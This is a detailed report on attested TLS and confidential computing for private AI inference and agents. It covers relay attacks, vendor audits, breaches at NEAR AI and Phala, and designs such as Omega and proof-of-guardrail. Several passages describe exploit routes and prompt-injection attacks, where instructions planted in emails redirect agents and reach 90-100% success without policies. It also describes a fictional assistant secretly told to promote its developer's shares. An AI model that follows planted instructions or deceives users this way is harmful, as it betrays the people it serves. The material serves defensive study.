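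A relay fails if the report belongs to the same connection at both ends. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, express this as a rule that must hold for every report e:

Client(e, x) and Server(e, y) ⇒ x = y

In this formula, x is the secret the client holds when it accepts the report, and y is the secret the server holds when it issues the report. The rule has three levels, depending on which secret it covers:

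- **Level 1:** the shared secret g^xy.
- **Level 2:** the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake.
- **Level 3:** the key that encrypts the client's actual data, such as the mail token.

A protocol that reaches one level also reaches those below it. The researchers used ProVerif to test seven ways of binding a report to a connection. ProVerif searches for attacks by someone who controls the network, while treating the cryptography itself as sound. The levels in the table below are from Sardar (2026). *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists who used each method. The "early exporter" is a value that both sides calculate from the client's opening message.

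| What the report contains | Highest level reached | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None | Meta, in an earlier specification |
| Client's attestation nonce | None | – |
| Early exporter | 1 | – |
| Server's public key | None | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | None | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's updated specification |
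| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | 1 | An early IETF draft |

None of the seven stops a relay attack. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker can forward the client's nonce to the honest machine and send back the resulting report without stealing any key.

Adding the public key helps only while the matching private key stays secret. The invoice agent's client relied on this method when it checked H(nonce || public key). If the VM's private key leaks, an attacker can get a fresh report from the honest VM and use the leaked key to pose as it. The client would see the right measurement, nonce and key, then send the mail token to the attacker.

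### How serious the relay flaw is

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential VMs, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* states that the attacker must first extract the server's TLS private key. This could happen through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in the way processors guess upcoming instructions.

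The relay makes stealing a key from a TEE more harmful, even though someone who can do that could probably steal the emails too. A moment's access to the key lets the attacker impersonate the machine from elsewhere until the key changes. A key can also leak without a break-in. Sardar and colleagues mention keys that someone else supplies to the TEE and keys made from poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

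An outsider exploiting the relay flaw would usually also have to get past the ordinary check of the server's certificate. The operator would not, because it owns the web address and can obtain a certificate for it. The flaw therefore matters most, like the hardware attacks, to customers who distrust the operator.

Sardar and colleagues go too far when they use severity scores to call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They rank its score of 7.5 above the hardware attacks, but TEE.fail and WireTap have no score because the chip makers exclude physical attacks, not because they are harmless. They also compare it with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw with the same score, but anyone on the internet could use Heartbleed to read a vulnerable server's memory without first stealing a key, as an attack on attested TLS requires.

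Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but argues that it applies only to one way of binding attestation to a connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and says its own design avoids the flaw. The narrower reading is still right, because the relay doesn't break the chip or the report, but it does break many real uses of them. A client that attests the wrong connection gains nothing from sound hardware.

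### Fixes for the connection

The most promising fix is to request the report after the handshake, when both ends can calculate a value from the finished connection's secret keys. Cocos AI adopted this in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, give the new formula:

binding = H(public key || exporter(label, nonce))

The exporter is a standard TLS function that derives the value from those keys. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine VM, each with different keys, so the value in the VM's report doesn't match the client's. The values differ even if the attacker has the VM's private key.

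Oina and Miladinovic claim level 2 for this design. Sardar and colleagues believe that attestation after the handshake can reach level 3, and in March 2026 they knew of no attacks on it, according to slides by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*. In a mailing-list post of the same title, Sardar (2026) acknowledges being an author of the proposed standard that takes this approach. Others can at least check the criticism of the rival designs with the published ProVerif models, and several IETF participants have reproduced the attacks.

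A sound formula doesn't help if the software never checks it. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated critical. One covered a flaw that let its software accept AMD reports in which the field for the binding value was empty or missing.

Other suppliers responded at different speeds. The maintainers of the industry prototype archived it in July. Privasys, which makes software for attested connections, published advisories on 3 September and the next day switched to attestation after the handshake. By the September draft, Edgeless Systems had published an advisory for Contrast, but Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable. They also still considered Meta's private AI service vulnerable, where an earlier review by Trail of Bits had missed the relay.

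*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different fix, TLSLatch. It puts a hash of the server's one-time value g^y in the report, and issues a report only if that value belongs to an active connection inside the VM. An attacker who substitutes another value fails the check, and one who forwards the genuine value can't calculate the shared secret. Existing applications need no changes. However, Sardar and colleagues argue that only a binding derived from a shared secret can prevent relays, and g^y is public. TLSLatch therefore depends heavily on correctly identifying which connections belong to the VM.

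There is no finished standard yet. An IETF working group called SEAT is developing one, and IETF rules require the group to leave TLS unchanged and to have researchers formally analyse the design while it is being written. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that by late September 2026 the group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases, while drafts for attestation during and after the handshake were still competing. The adopted document began as a draft whose goals included tying evidence to both the connection and an identifier for the machine, and using attestation to supplement the usual certificate check rather than replace it (IETF).

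### Proof of where the machine is

Binding a report to the connection doesn't protect against a stolen attestation key, because whoever holds the key can sign a false report with the right binding value. The client also has to learn which machine it has reached, or at least who has custody of it.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation the machine belongs to. If the customer trusts that organisation to guard its servers, a key stolen from a server elsewhere is no longer enough to divert the connection. The design also aims to stop relays, but it assumes that a TLS private key can leak only through a physical attack. This assumption seems too optimistic, given the examples of poor random numbers and keys supplied from outside. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) has the related goal of assuring customers that a confidential VM is running in a data centre.

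Such proofs bring back some of the trust that TEEs were meant to remove. The customer must again trust the cloud provider to keep people away from the hardware, but not to refrain from reading memory through software. This requires much less trust, and an auditor can check the provider's physical security by inspecting locks and access records. If the operator owns the data centre, though, the proof only confirms that the machine is held by the party the customer needs protection from. Somebody must also maintain a trustworthy list of machines, and IETF participants have asked how a client would obtain the legitimate chip identifiers.

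### Updates, mixed hardware and hidden users

**Revocation and updates** help once someone knows about a problem. A chip maker can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, and clients that check for revocation will then reject reports signed with that key. But an attacker can keep using a key if nobody notices the theft. A firmware update can close the route that software used to reach a secret, but it can't replace a secret fixed in the chip's fuses. Clients that handle sensitive data may reasonably refuse EPYC Milan.

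**Using several makers' chips** works better for builds than for private data. The invoice agent has to read the emails, so running a copy on each of two makers' chips would give a thief two places to steal them. An operator could split the key to the stored emails between the two, so that neither half works alone, but some machine must still combine the halves. TEE.fail also worked against both makers' chips.

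**Hiding which machine serves which user** makes it harder to target someone. Suppose a relay run by another company removes the user's identity and sends each request to a random machine. If an attacker controls m machines out of N, the chance that at least one of a user's k requests reaches them is:

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If one machine in 1,000 is compromised, a single request has a 0.1% chance of exposure, and the chance that at least one of 100 requests is exposed is about 9.5%. The attacker can't choose whose requests arrive, so spying on a particular customer would require compromising a large share of the machines.

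This method works less well for agents than for single questions. The mail token identifies the customer to whichever machine opens it, and a task that runs for hours either stays on one machine or leaves saved state for the next. The method also needs a fixed public list of machines, since an operator with one stolen key could otherwise invent any number of fake machines.

### Where attestation still helps

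The table shows how these findings apply to the invoice agent, assuming the client checks the reports itself and outsiders have traced the measurement to source code.

| Adversary | Does the signing key stay in the chip? | Does memory protection hold? | Does the client reach the attested machine? | What attestation adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant who escapes from a sandbox to the host | Usually, if firmware is current | Mostly, apart from side channels | Yes, unless the tenant can redirect traffic | A further barrier around the emails |
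| Administrator of the host, with remote access only | Yes, except on chips with a known software attack | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the report is bound to the connection's secrets | The most: without it, the administrator could read everything |
| Technician who can open the server | No | No | Not needed for the attack | Some deterrence, because the attack takes equipment and time |
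| Operator that owns the machines | Only if it chooses not to extract the key | Only if it chooses not to tamper | Only if it chooses not to divert the connection | Protection from individual staff, but not from the company |
| Network attacker without a stolen key | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the report contains only a nonce and the client skips the certificate check | Evidence of which software is at the other end |
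| Network attacker with an attestation key from any chip | No | Yes, but the data goes elsewhere | Only if the client can verify the machine's identity | Nothing without that check |
| Sender of a malicious email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, because the attested agent reads the email |
| Dishonest chip maker | No assurance | No assurance | No assurance | Nothing |

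## What private inference services let outsiders verify

Private inference means running a model inside a TEE so that the operator cannot read prompts and answers. For the invoice agent, it would protect the text on the model server. A customer can judge such a service by asking five questions. Is the source code public? Can outsiders reproduce the build? Does a public log list every release? Does the customer's own software check the attestation report? Who holds the root key that makes the report believable? Apple has published the fullest answers to these questions.

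### How an Apple device decides where to send data

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to servers that the company calls Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, sets five requirements:

- The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- Technical limits enforce the guarantees, which must not depend on outside equipment such as load balancers.
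- Apple's staff have no special access, even while they are fixing an outage.
- An attacker cannot target one chosen user without attacking much of the system.
- Researchers can check the guarantees and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

The user's device does the checking. It first sends a short description of the request that leaves out the user's identity, and a load balancer replies with a group of servers that are probably free. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its measurements with a public transparency log. It then encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it, which excludes any server running unlisted software. These checks run automatically for every user, which matters because hardly anyone would check an attestation report by hand.

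Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers use its own chips and a cut-down version of its operating systems. Apple left out remote command lines, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so only statistics it defined in advance can leave a server. Each restart creates new random disk keys, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. A server runs only code Apple has signed and cannot load more code while running. The attestation therefore covers every program, whereas an Intel confidential VM can load unmeasured programs later.

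Apple also plans for an attacker who can open a server, a case Intel and AMD exclude. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch. Several teams recheck the server at the data centre while an observer from outside Apple watches. In case someone still compromises a server, Apple hides which user each request comes from. A relay run by another company removes the device's IP address, and the device proves its right to use the service with a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user.

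Apple promised to publish the complete software image of every production release within 90 days of its entering the log, or when the relevant software update comes out, if that is sooner. Until then, devices may trust a release whose hash is public but whose code nobody outside Apple has seen.

Apple also gives researchers a version of the server software that runs on a Mac, the source code of some security-critical parts, and rewards for important findings. It publishes the server's bootloader and security processor firmware in readable form, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

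### Apple vouches for its own servers

In *PCC*, a commentary from the week of the announcement, Trail of Bits calls the security design excellent but expects attestation to give users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple designs the chips, certifies each server's key, signs the permitted software, runs the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. Apple could therefore obtain a false report without outside help or an attack on a chip, whereas a dishonest operator with Intel machines would need either Intel's help or a successful attack.

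The transparency log doesn't prevent Apple from forging an attestation report. If Apple certified a key that it held outside a real server, it could sign a false report containing the measurements of a logged release, as a thief could with a stolen chip key. The relay would still make it hard for Apple to choose whose data it received.

Trail of Bits wrote before Apple had released any code and didn't know how much researchers would get. Apple has since released the research environment and part of the source code, but it still holds the keys. *OpenPcc* (June 2026), a research paper that compares private inference designs and proposes its own, calls Apple's guarantees "questionable" because the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. It also finds that outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's images, since much of the surrounding code and the build process remain private. Researchers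 can therefore examine the program that runs, but they have to reverse-engineer most of it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) gives users very strong protection against a rogue employee or a thief in the data centre. However, its protection against Apple itself, perhaps acting under a secret government order, depends on Apple's honesty about its own hardware.

### The same questions for other services

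The table is current as of early December 2026. The entries for three smaller companies, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, rely partly on checks that volunteers made between May and November. "Undisclosed" means the operator has not publicly answered the question, and "unclear" means public accounts are not enough to settle it.

| Service | Source code public? | Build reproducible? | Public log? | Does the customer's software check the report? | Who holds the root key? |
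|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | Some | No | Yes, for every release | Yes, automatically | Apple |
| Google Private AI Compute | No | No | Unclear | Possible, according to *OpenPcc* | AMD for processors, Google for AI chips |
| Meta Private Processing | Not in full | Not fully | Yes, at least for approved machines | Yes, in WhatsApp | AMD and NVIDIA |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Promised, but method undisclosed | Undisclosed |
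| Phala | Mostly | Unclear | None for its key service in May | With a separate tool | Intel and NVIDIA |
| NEAR AI | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for configurations | With a suitable client | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Venice | Unclear for its own servers | Depends on the supplier | Depends on the supplier | With an add-on | Intel and NVIDIA |

**Google** combines AMD's confidential VMs with TPUs, its own AI chips. It has published a summary of an audit by the security firm NCC Group, but neither the source code nor the binaries, so an outsider who receives a measurement from Google has no program to compare it with. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about the root key. Its comparison table says that Google separates the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, but its text says that Google fills both roles. The text is more convincing, because AMD can vouch only for the processor, and the TPU also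 handles the prompt in readable form.

**Meta** built Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages, which its servers normally cannot read. Before the launch it hired Trail of Bits, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four, all of which Meta fixed:

- The server read some settings after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used one called `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load extra code into a program, to record every message. The report would still have looked correct.
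- The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to invent a device with permission to read protected memory.
- WhatsApp's client believed the firmware version stated in the report. AMD's certificate for the chip's key contains a signed version number, but the client didn't compare the two, so a compromised machine could claim to have the latest fixes.
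- The report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could keep using its report and keys to impersonate Meta's service.

Meta fixed the last problem with a nonce from the TLS connection, but this still allowed the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues later reported. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems fully and four partly. It left the other eight, which were minor, and explained why. Outsiders still could not fully reproduce the software, so they had to trust that Meta's binaries contained no backdoor.

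The audit says more about Private Processing than Google's published material says about its own service.

OpenAI announced Private Inference on 29 September 2026 and began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside "attested confidential environments" whose security can be "independently verified". OpenAI calls the product an alpha and has given no date for general release. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the price is undisclosed and concludes that privacy is changing from a promise not to look at data into an architecture that makes looking impossible. So far the public has only OpenAI's description to judge whether this is true of its service, though pilot customers may know more.

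### Volunteer audits of Venice, Phala and NEAR AI

Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil run models with public weights in TEEs made by other companies. The operator therefore doesn't hold the root key, which answers the main objection to PCC. Venice resells access to some of Phala's and NEAR AI's models. In March, NEAR AI (2026) told Venice's users that "nobody, including the infrastructure provider, can see the data at all". Phala said that Venice's users could verify that nobody had tampered with the model.

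To test how far attestation supports Venice's claims, Juraj Bednar wrote a program that runs on the user's machine, checks Venice's attestation and encrypts prompts before they leave (*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, 2026). He found that Venice saw only encrypted text. A gateway run by Phala inside a TEE decrypted each prompt and passed it to a second attested machine, which sent it on to a GPU server.

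The chain had several gaps. The gateway used a development version of dstack, an open-source framework for running software in TEEs, and compiled its own code each time it started, so the attestation report didn't identify one fixed program. An administrator might also have had a key to log in to the TEE, and the report would not have shown it. When the next machine failed a check, the gateway recorded the failure but kept sending data. The measurements did not cover the model's weights, contrary to what Phala had told users. Bednar still considers the chain much better evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs.

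Andrew Miller runs a tracker, *Is private inference real yet?*, that requests attestation evidence from such providers every day. In a snapshot from May 2026, one of 22 entries passed every automatic check. The figure exaggerates the problem, since some entries failed only because a server timed out or a model was no longer available. The tracker also relied on a Phala tool that read results from NVIDIA's and Intel's verification services without checking the signatures.

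Miller combined the automatic checks with a review of who could change each system. NEAR AI did comparatively well because it recorded the hash of every new configuration on a public blockchain, which works as a log. This result depends on using a strict client that compares the hashes itself, because NEAR AI's own gateway would accept any up-to-date Intel TDX machine. On 5 May, this kind of client also detected the model Qwen 3.5 answering a request for DeepSeek V3.1. Phala did badly because its models ran on development images that let the operator log in.

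### Miller's November examination

The canary campaign and a break-in at NEAR AI led Miller to examine the TEE-based providers again in November. He went through public code, attestation evidence and other volunteers' reviews. By his account, he looked for places where the host could change what code runs in the TEE, or what that code can reach, without changing the attestation report. He found a different weakness at each of the three providers.

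Phala was vulnerable because a developer mode had bypassed the trusted execution environment (TEE) on its breached server. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems. Miller believes the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, which was most of Phala's traffic, but sent none after 11 November.

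Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside **NEAR AI**'s TEE. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source program with a route for updating a model's weights. That route can also run code, so operators should protect it with a password. NEAR AI had not set one and relied on a proxy to block outside requests. The attacker used a flaw in the proxy to reach one of SGLang's administrative routes and run the code.

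According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users, and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system that didn't use a TEE. NEAR AI fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials and told the affected users. It says it now examines the software inside the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

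Outsiders came close to preventing the break-in. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. It noted the missing password in August, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected the routes. But it missed the route that could run code and the hole in the proxy, the two flaws that made these weaknesses exploitable.

Venice's weakness was in how it returned answers. The client sends a key that the TEE uses to encrypt the answer, but the key travels outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part every time, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answer. A researcher known as KTibow, who reported the flaw, pointed out that Venice or Phala could also insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one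 by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers share, a review of dstack by the security firm zkSecurity. The firm's *Audit Reports* dates the review to May 2025, before many of the changes that volunteers have since examined.

These providers look worse than Google or OpenAI partly because they publish more. Nobody outside Google could find a missing password in its configuration, because the configuration is secret. The NEAR AI case also shows that after a weakness is published, somebody still has to understand it and fix it before an attacker exploits it. Volunteers don't have time to check every release and aren't obliged to.

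### Anthropic's design with a small trusted program

Anthropic has described a way to keep most of this changing software away from readable prompts. The problem it addresses is that a model server is large and its engineers modify it often, so attesting all of it would make every update a security event. Its 2025 design with the research company Pattern Labs puts the sensitive work in a small program, the loader. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* summarises the steps:

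1. The request arrives at Anthropic encrypted.
2. An API server decrypts it, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again.
3. The main model server, which the design treats as untrusted, passes the encrypted request to the loader.
4. The loader runs on a separate virtual machine. It decrypts the request and sends it to the AI chip.
5. The loader encrypts the answer and returns it through the same servers.

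The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code first. A key server releases decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation. With this design, an engineer could change the main model server without gaining access to prompts.

This design has clear gaps as a privacy guarantee for customers. The API server also reads the request, and Anthropic does not describe that server's security. Not all AI chips supported confidential computing, so Anthropic expected to rely on its cloud providers to protect the hypervisor and the data centre. If Anthropic runs the key server, the customer has to trust Anthropic's rules for releasing keys. Anthropic was considering key servers run by other parties, which would solve this problem.

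Anthropic described the work as early research and said it was too soon to predict what features might follow. It has not announced a service that gives customers this protection. The paper is therefore not evidence of how Anthropic handles Claude customers' prompts today.

### OpenPcc on ordinary hardware

*OpenPcc* tries to give users protection like Apple's on hardware that anyone can buy. It is separate from OpenPCC, a standard described on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. The prototype runs Llama 3 8B, a small public model, on an Intel TDX server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware instead of the operator.

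The attestation exchange resembles the invoice agent's, but Intel's verification service checks the processor and GPU together and signs a single result for the client to check. A gateway forwards the encrypted text and caches the signed result for up to five minutes so that later requests can reuse it.

Reuse matters because producing a result takes about 2,032 milliseconds, while the client's checks take 1.53. If N requests share one result, the average cost in milliseconds is:

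cost per request = 2,032/N + 1.53

The overhead is about two seconds for a single request, but it falls to 21.9 milliseconds per request when spread over 100 requests and 3.6 milliseconds when spread over 1,000. The prototype generates about 88 tokens a second for one user, so it could produce around 200 answers of 128 tokens in five minutes, with an overhead of about 11 milliseconds each.

Compared with the same service without any TEE protection, the complete system had a 6.7% longer median delay before the first token across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The largest increase was 28.9%, for one very short prompt, and the increase was under 1% with the longest prompts and most requests. After the first token, text appeared about 4% more slowly at the median. Users would barely notice these delays, but the test provides little evidence about a large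 model spread over many GPUs, which have to exchange encrypted data with one another.

The prototype's security checks are looser than the design suggests. Its client accepts Intel machines whose firmware status is "OutOfDate", which could include machines with known flaws. According to the paper, the client compares measurements of the firmware, operating system and model-serving program. But the description of the prototype mentions only the register for the virtual machine's firmware. If the client checks only that register, it would miss changes to the operating system or the model-serving program.

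The paper leaves side channels out of scope, and the design does not stop an operator that owns the servers from opening one. OpenPcc has outside certifiers, but it lacks protection against intruders equivalent to what Apple gives its hardware, which Apple certifies itself.

### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

A service that hides prompts from its operator also hides misuse. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack. If a system deletes every conversation after checking it, it cannot link the two.

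Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic stored business customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models. Many regulated companies found this difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes an alternative for them in which the data stays in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send alerts to the customer. The announcement does not promise a TEE or attestation, so customers would control the stored data but have no way to verify how Anthropic's model servers handle the text.

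OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated software to look for patterns across stored conversations. It is a separate product from Private Inference, although OpenAI sells the two together as Private Intelligence. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the conversations can stay on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI can store them encrypted with keys that only the customer has. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

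OpenAI makes an exception to zero data retention for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps them for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. Private Safety Processing doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

The software that classifies conversations has to read them, even if OpenAI's staff cannot. The August announcement doesn't explain where that software runs or how customers can tell what it reports. OpenAI has since published a white paper, which customers can check for the same evidence that a private inference service needs to provide: a measurement of the classifier, a way to trace it to source code, and a log of its versions.

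A public log of classifier versions is especially important here because whoever defines the alert categories decides what the classifier looks for in each conversation. If an alert can name one of 16 categories, it carries four bits of information, far too little to contain an invoice. But an operator, or a government that put pressure on it, could add a category for conversations that mention a particular journalist. Every alert would still be tiny, and OpenAI's staff would still never see a prompt. The log would give outsiders a chance to notice the new category if they could read the classifier's rules, but publishing those rules in full would also help people avoid detection.

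In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that encryption and attestation can improve privacy and safety together. This is plausible if the alternative to private monitoring is letting staff read everything. It is harder to reconcile with Apple's requirement that nobody can target a chosen user, because Apple removes the link between a user and their requests, and Private Safety Processing needs that link to find patterns. A service can check each request inside the TEE without knowing who sent it, as Meta does with a model that reviews message summaries. Anthropic has considered having its loader refuse to run a request unless a safety classifier has signed it. Neither method would catch an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests.

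False alarms are also harder to resolve when the operator can't see the evidence. OpenAI may restrict an account based on a category and a severity score. The customer can read the conversation and appeal, but may have to show OpenAI the text the system was supposed to keep private.

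## What attestation leaves out when the service is an agent

A private inference service attests the server that runs the model, but an agent's loop, connectors, sandbox and memory usually run elsewhere. The model server could pass every check while a customer's invoices leaked from another part of the platform.

### Where the invoices leave the attested server

The table follows the invoice task on a platform that uses private inference for its model and ordinary servers for everything else.

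| Step | Where the text is readable | Covered by the model server's report? |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends the request | Agent loop | No |
| The model decides to search the mailbox | Model server | Yes |
| The connector fetches the emails | Mail provider, connector proxy, agent loop | No |
| The model reads the emails and writes a program | Model server | Yes |
| The program extracts amounts from the PDFs | Sandbox | No |
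| The program looks up an exchange rate | Rate website, and the egress proxy if it decrypts requests | No |
| The model drafts the report | Model server | Yes |
| A second connector files the report | Agent loop, connector proxy, shared folder | No |
| The platform saves the session | Storage | No |

The customer also no longer controls the attestation check. A private inference service encrypts text between the model server and its client, which here is the agent loop run by the operator. The operator's software therefore requests the attestation report, checks it and decides whether to send the emails to the model server. The customer has to trust the operator to do this, unless the customer runs the loop or can verify an attestation of it too.

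Attesting every component would still not establish how the agent will behave, because its behaviour depends on what it reads. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that current methods identify an agent's container, such as a certificate or a running process, but not the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the intent behind the next tool call. A correctly identified agent can act outside its task a moment later because it follows a planted instruction or the model makes a mistake.

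*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a wider check, in which software compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. So far this check exists only in a simulation without signed reports, and it is not repeated for agents that the request reaches later. Even a finished version could cover only what exists before the run, because nobody can publish a reference value for an email that hasn't arrived yet.

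### Many agents in one confidential VM

Omega, the research system described earlier, attests much more of the agent than its model. Bodea and colleagues set three requirements for an agent that users can trust in someone else's cloud:

- The agent's code, model, memory and messages stay private and unaltered even if the cloud operator is hostile.
- Users can verify every component that shapes the agent's behaviour, whoever supplied it.
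- Software outside the agent checks each outside action against a policy and records it.

Giving each agent its own confidential VM would provide isolation, but AMD's technology supports only about 500 such VMs per machine, and each took about 18 seconds to start. Omega instead puts many agents in one confidential VM and uses AMD's privilege levels to protect the software that controls the agents. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The platform software runs at the next level and starts agents, checks their actions and operates the disk and GPU. Agents and the model-serving program run at the lowest level. Agents have no direct network access, so the platform software makes each tool call at their request.

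All the agents share the lowest of AMD's levels, so the levels do not separate them from one another. Instead, the platform software gives each agent its own memory. A flaw in this software could expose one agent's data to another inside the same attested VM.

Omega combines the identities of the components as follows:

1. On first use, the user checks the platform through the same kind of nonce-and-key exchange as the invoice agent's client. The AMD processor's report also contains a hash of the GPU's report, and Omega sends measurements of the platform software with it.
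2. When an agent first runs, Omega measures its code, its model, any adapters (small files that adjust a model's weights) and the policy set by the agent's supplier. It stores the results.
3. For each request, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the answer. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in one report, and returns the report with the answer.

Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because each request requires measuring only what is new. They used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that a valid report means a genuine Omega system computed the answer. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound and that Omega has a secure channel to the registry that supplies its components.

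This combined identity covers little outside the VM. The paper lists attestation of tools and tool servers as the defence against poisoned tools, but an ordinary mail provider doesn't issue attestation reports, so Omega can confirm that it has reached the provider but not which software will handle its requests.

Omega records each agent's start, tool calls, policy decisions and results in an append-only log, and the user receives the relevant part with the answer. It encrypts stored entries and numbers them with a trusted counter, so the host can't alter an entry or restore an old copy unnoticed. The agent's long-term memory has the same protection against changes by the cloud provider. But if the agent has saved an instruction from a malicious email, Omega protects that instruction too.

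### What Omega costs and what its policies stop

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Start an agent | About 0.1 seconds |
| Attest the platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Attest the model | 15.6 seconds |
| Attest the agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Attest the input and answer | About 0.2 seconds |
| Check a tool call against the policy | 0.04 seconds |

Attesting everything takes almost 26 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of the results, so each later request takes about 0.2 seconds. In tests on imitation websites, each turn took 5–20% less time than with a separate confidential VM for every agent. Turns took 7% longer on average than with ordinary VMs and 36% longer than with containers, neither of which had such protection. These comparisons exclude the time Omega spends calculating measurements.

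The prototype behind these figures did not yet use AMD's privilege levels, and the tests ran without the trusted boot that measures the platform software. Bodea and colleagues estimate that using the levels would add at most 0.03% to task time. The results are good evidence that the design's overhead is acceptable, but they provide little evidence about whether its isolation would withstand an attack.

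Omega's policies can restrict the destination of a tool call, the function, its arguments and the number of calls, or require the user's approval. In simplified notation, a rule for the invoice agent might be:

allow if function = "save_file" and folder = "Invoices" and number of calls ≤ 1

The agent can then save one file in one folder, and the platform software rejects any other attempt to save, whatever the model produces.

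Bodea and colleagues tested such policies against five kinds of attack that planted instructions in the model's input. No attacks succeeded with a policy in place, compared with 90–100% without one, depending on the kind of attack. However, the researchers wrote the policies to match the attacks they were testing, and the tools were imitations. The defence against an instruction to increase a payment was to ask the user, which works only if the user notices the wrong amount.

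Blocking the harm only partly restored the model's ability to do its task. The strongest model tested made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use and 71% after the researchers planted instructions. With the planted instructions still in place and the policy switched on, it made the correct call for 81%.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that attestation alone can't show how an agent's secret code behaves, as with other closed-source software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution that keeps the agent private and attests only a public guardrail around it. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers and blocks those that break its rules.

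The proof is meant to expose false advertising. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives the example of a fictional investment assistant that promises fact-checked answers. Its developer has switched off the fact checker and secretly told the model to promote the company's own shares. Users can't detect this from the conversation. With a proof of guardrail, they could:

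1. The TEE loads and measures a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper, which passes the agent's messages and tool calls through the guardrail.
3. For each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement m and the value d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's message and r is the answer.
4. The user checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of a wrapper built from the public source code, and recalculates d.

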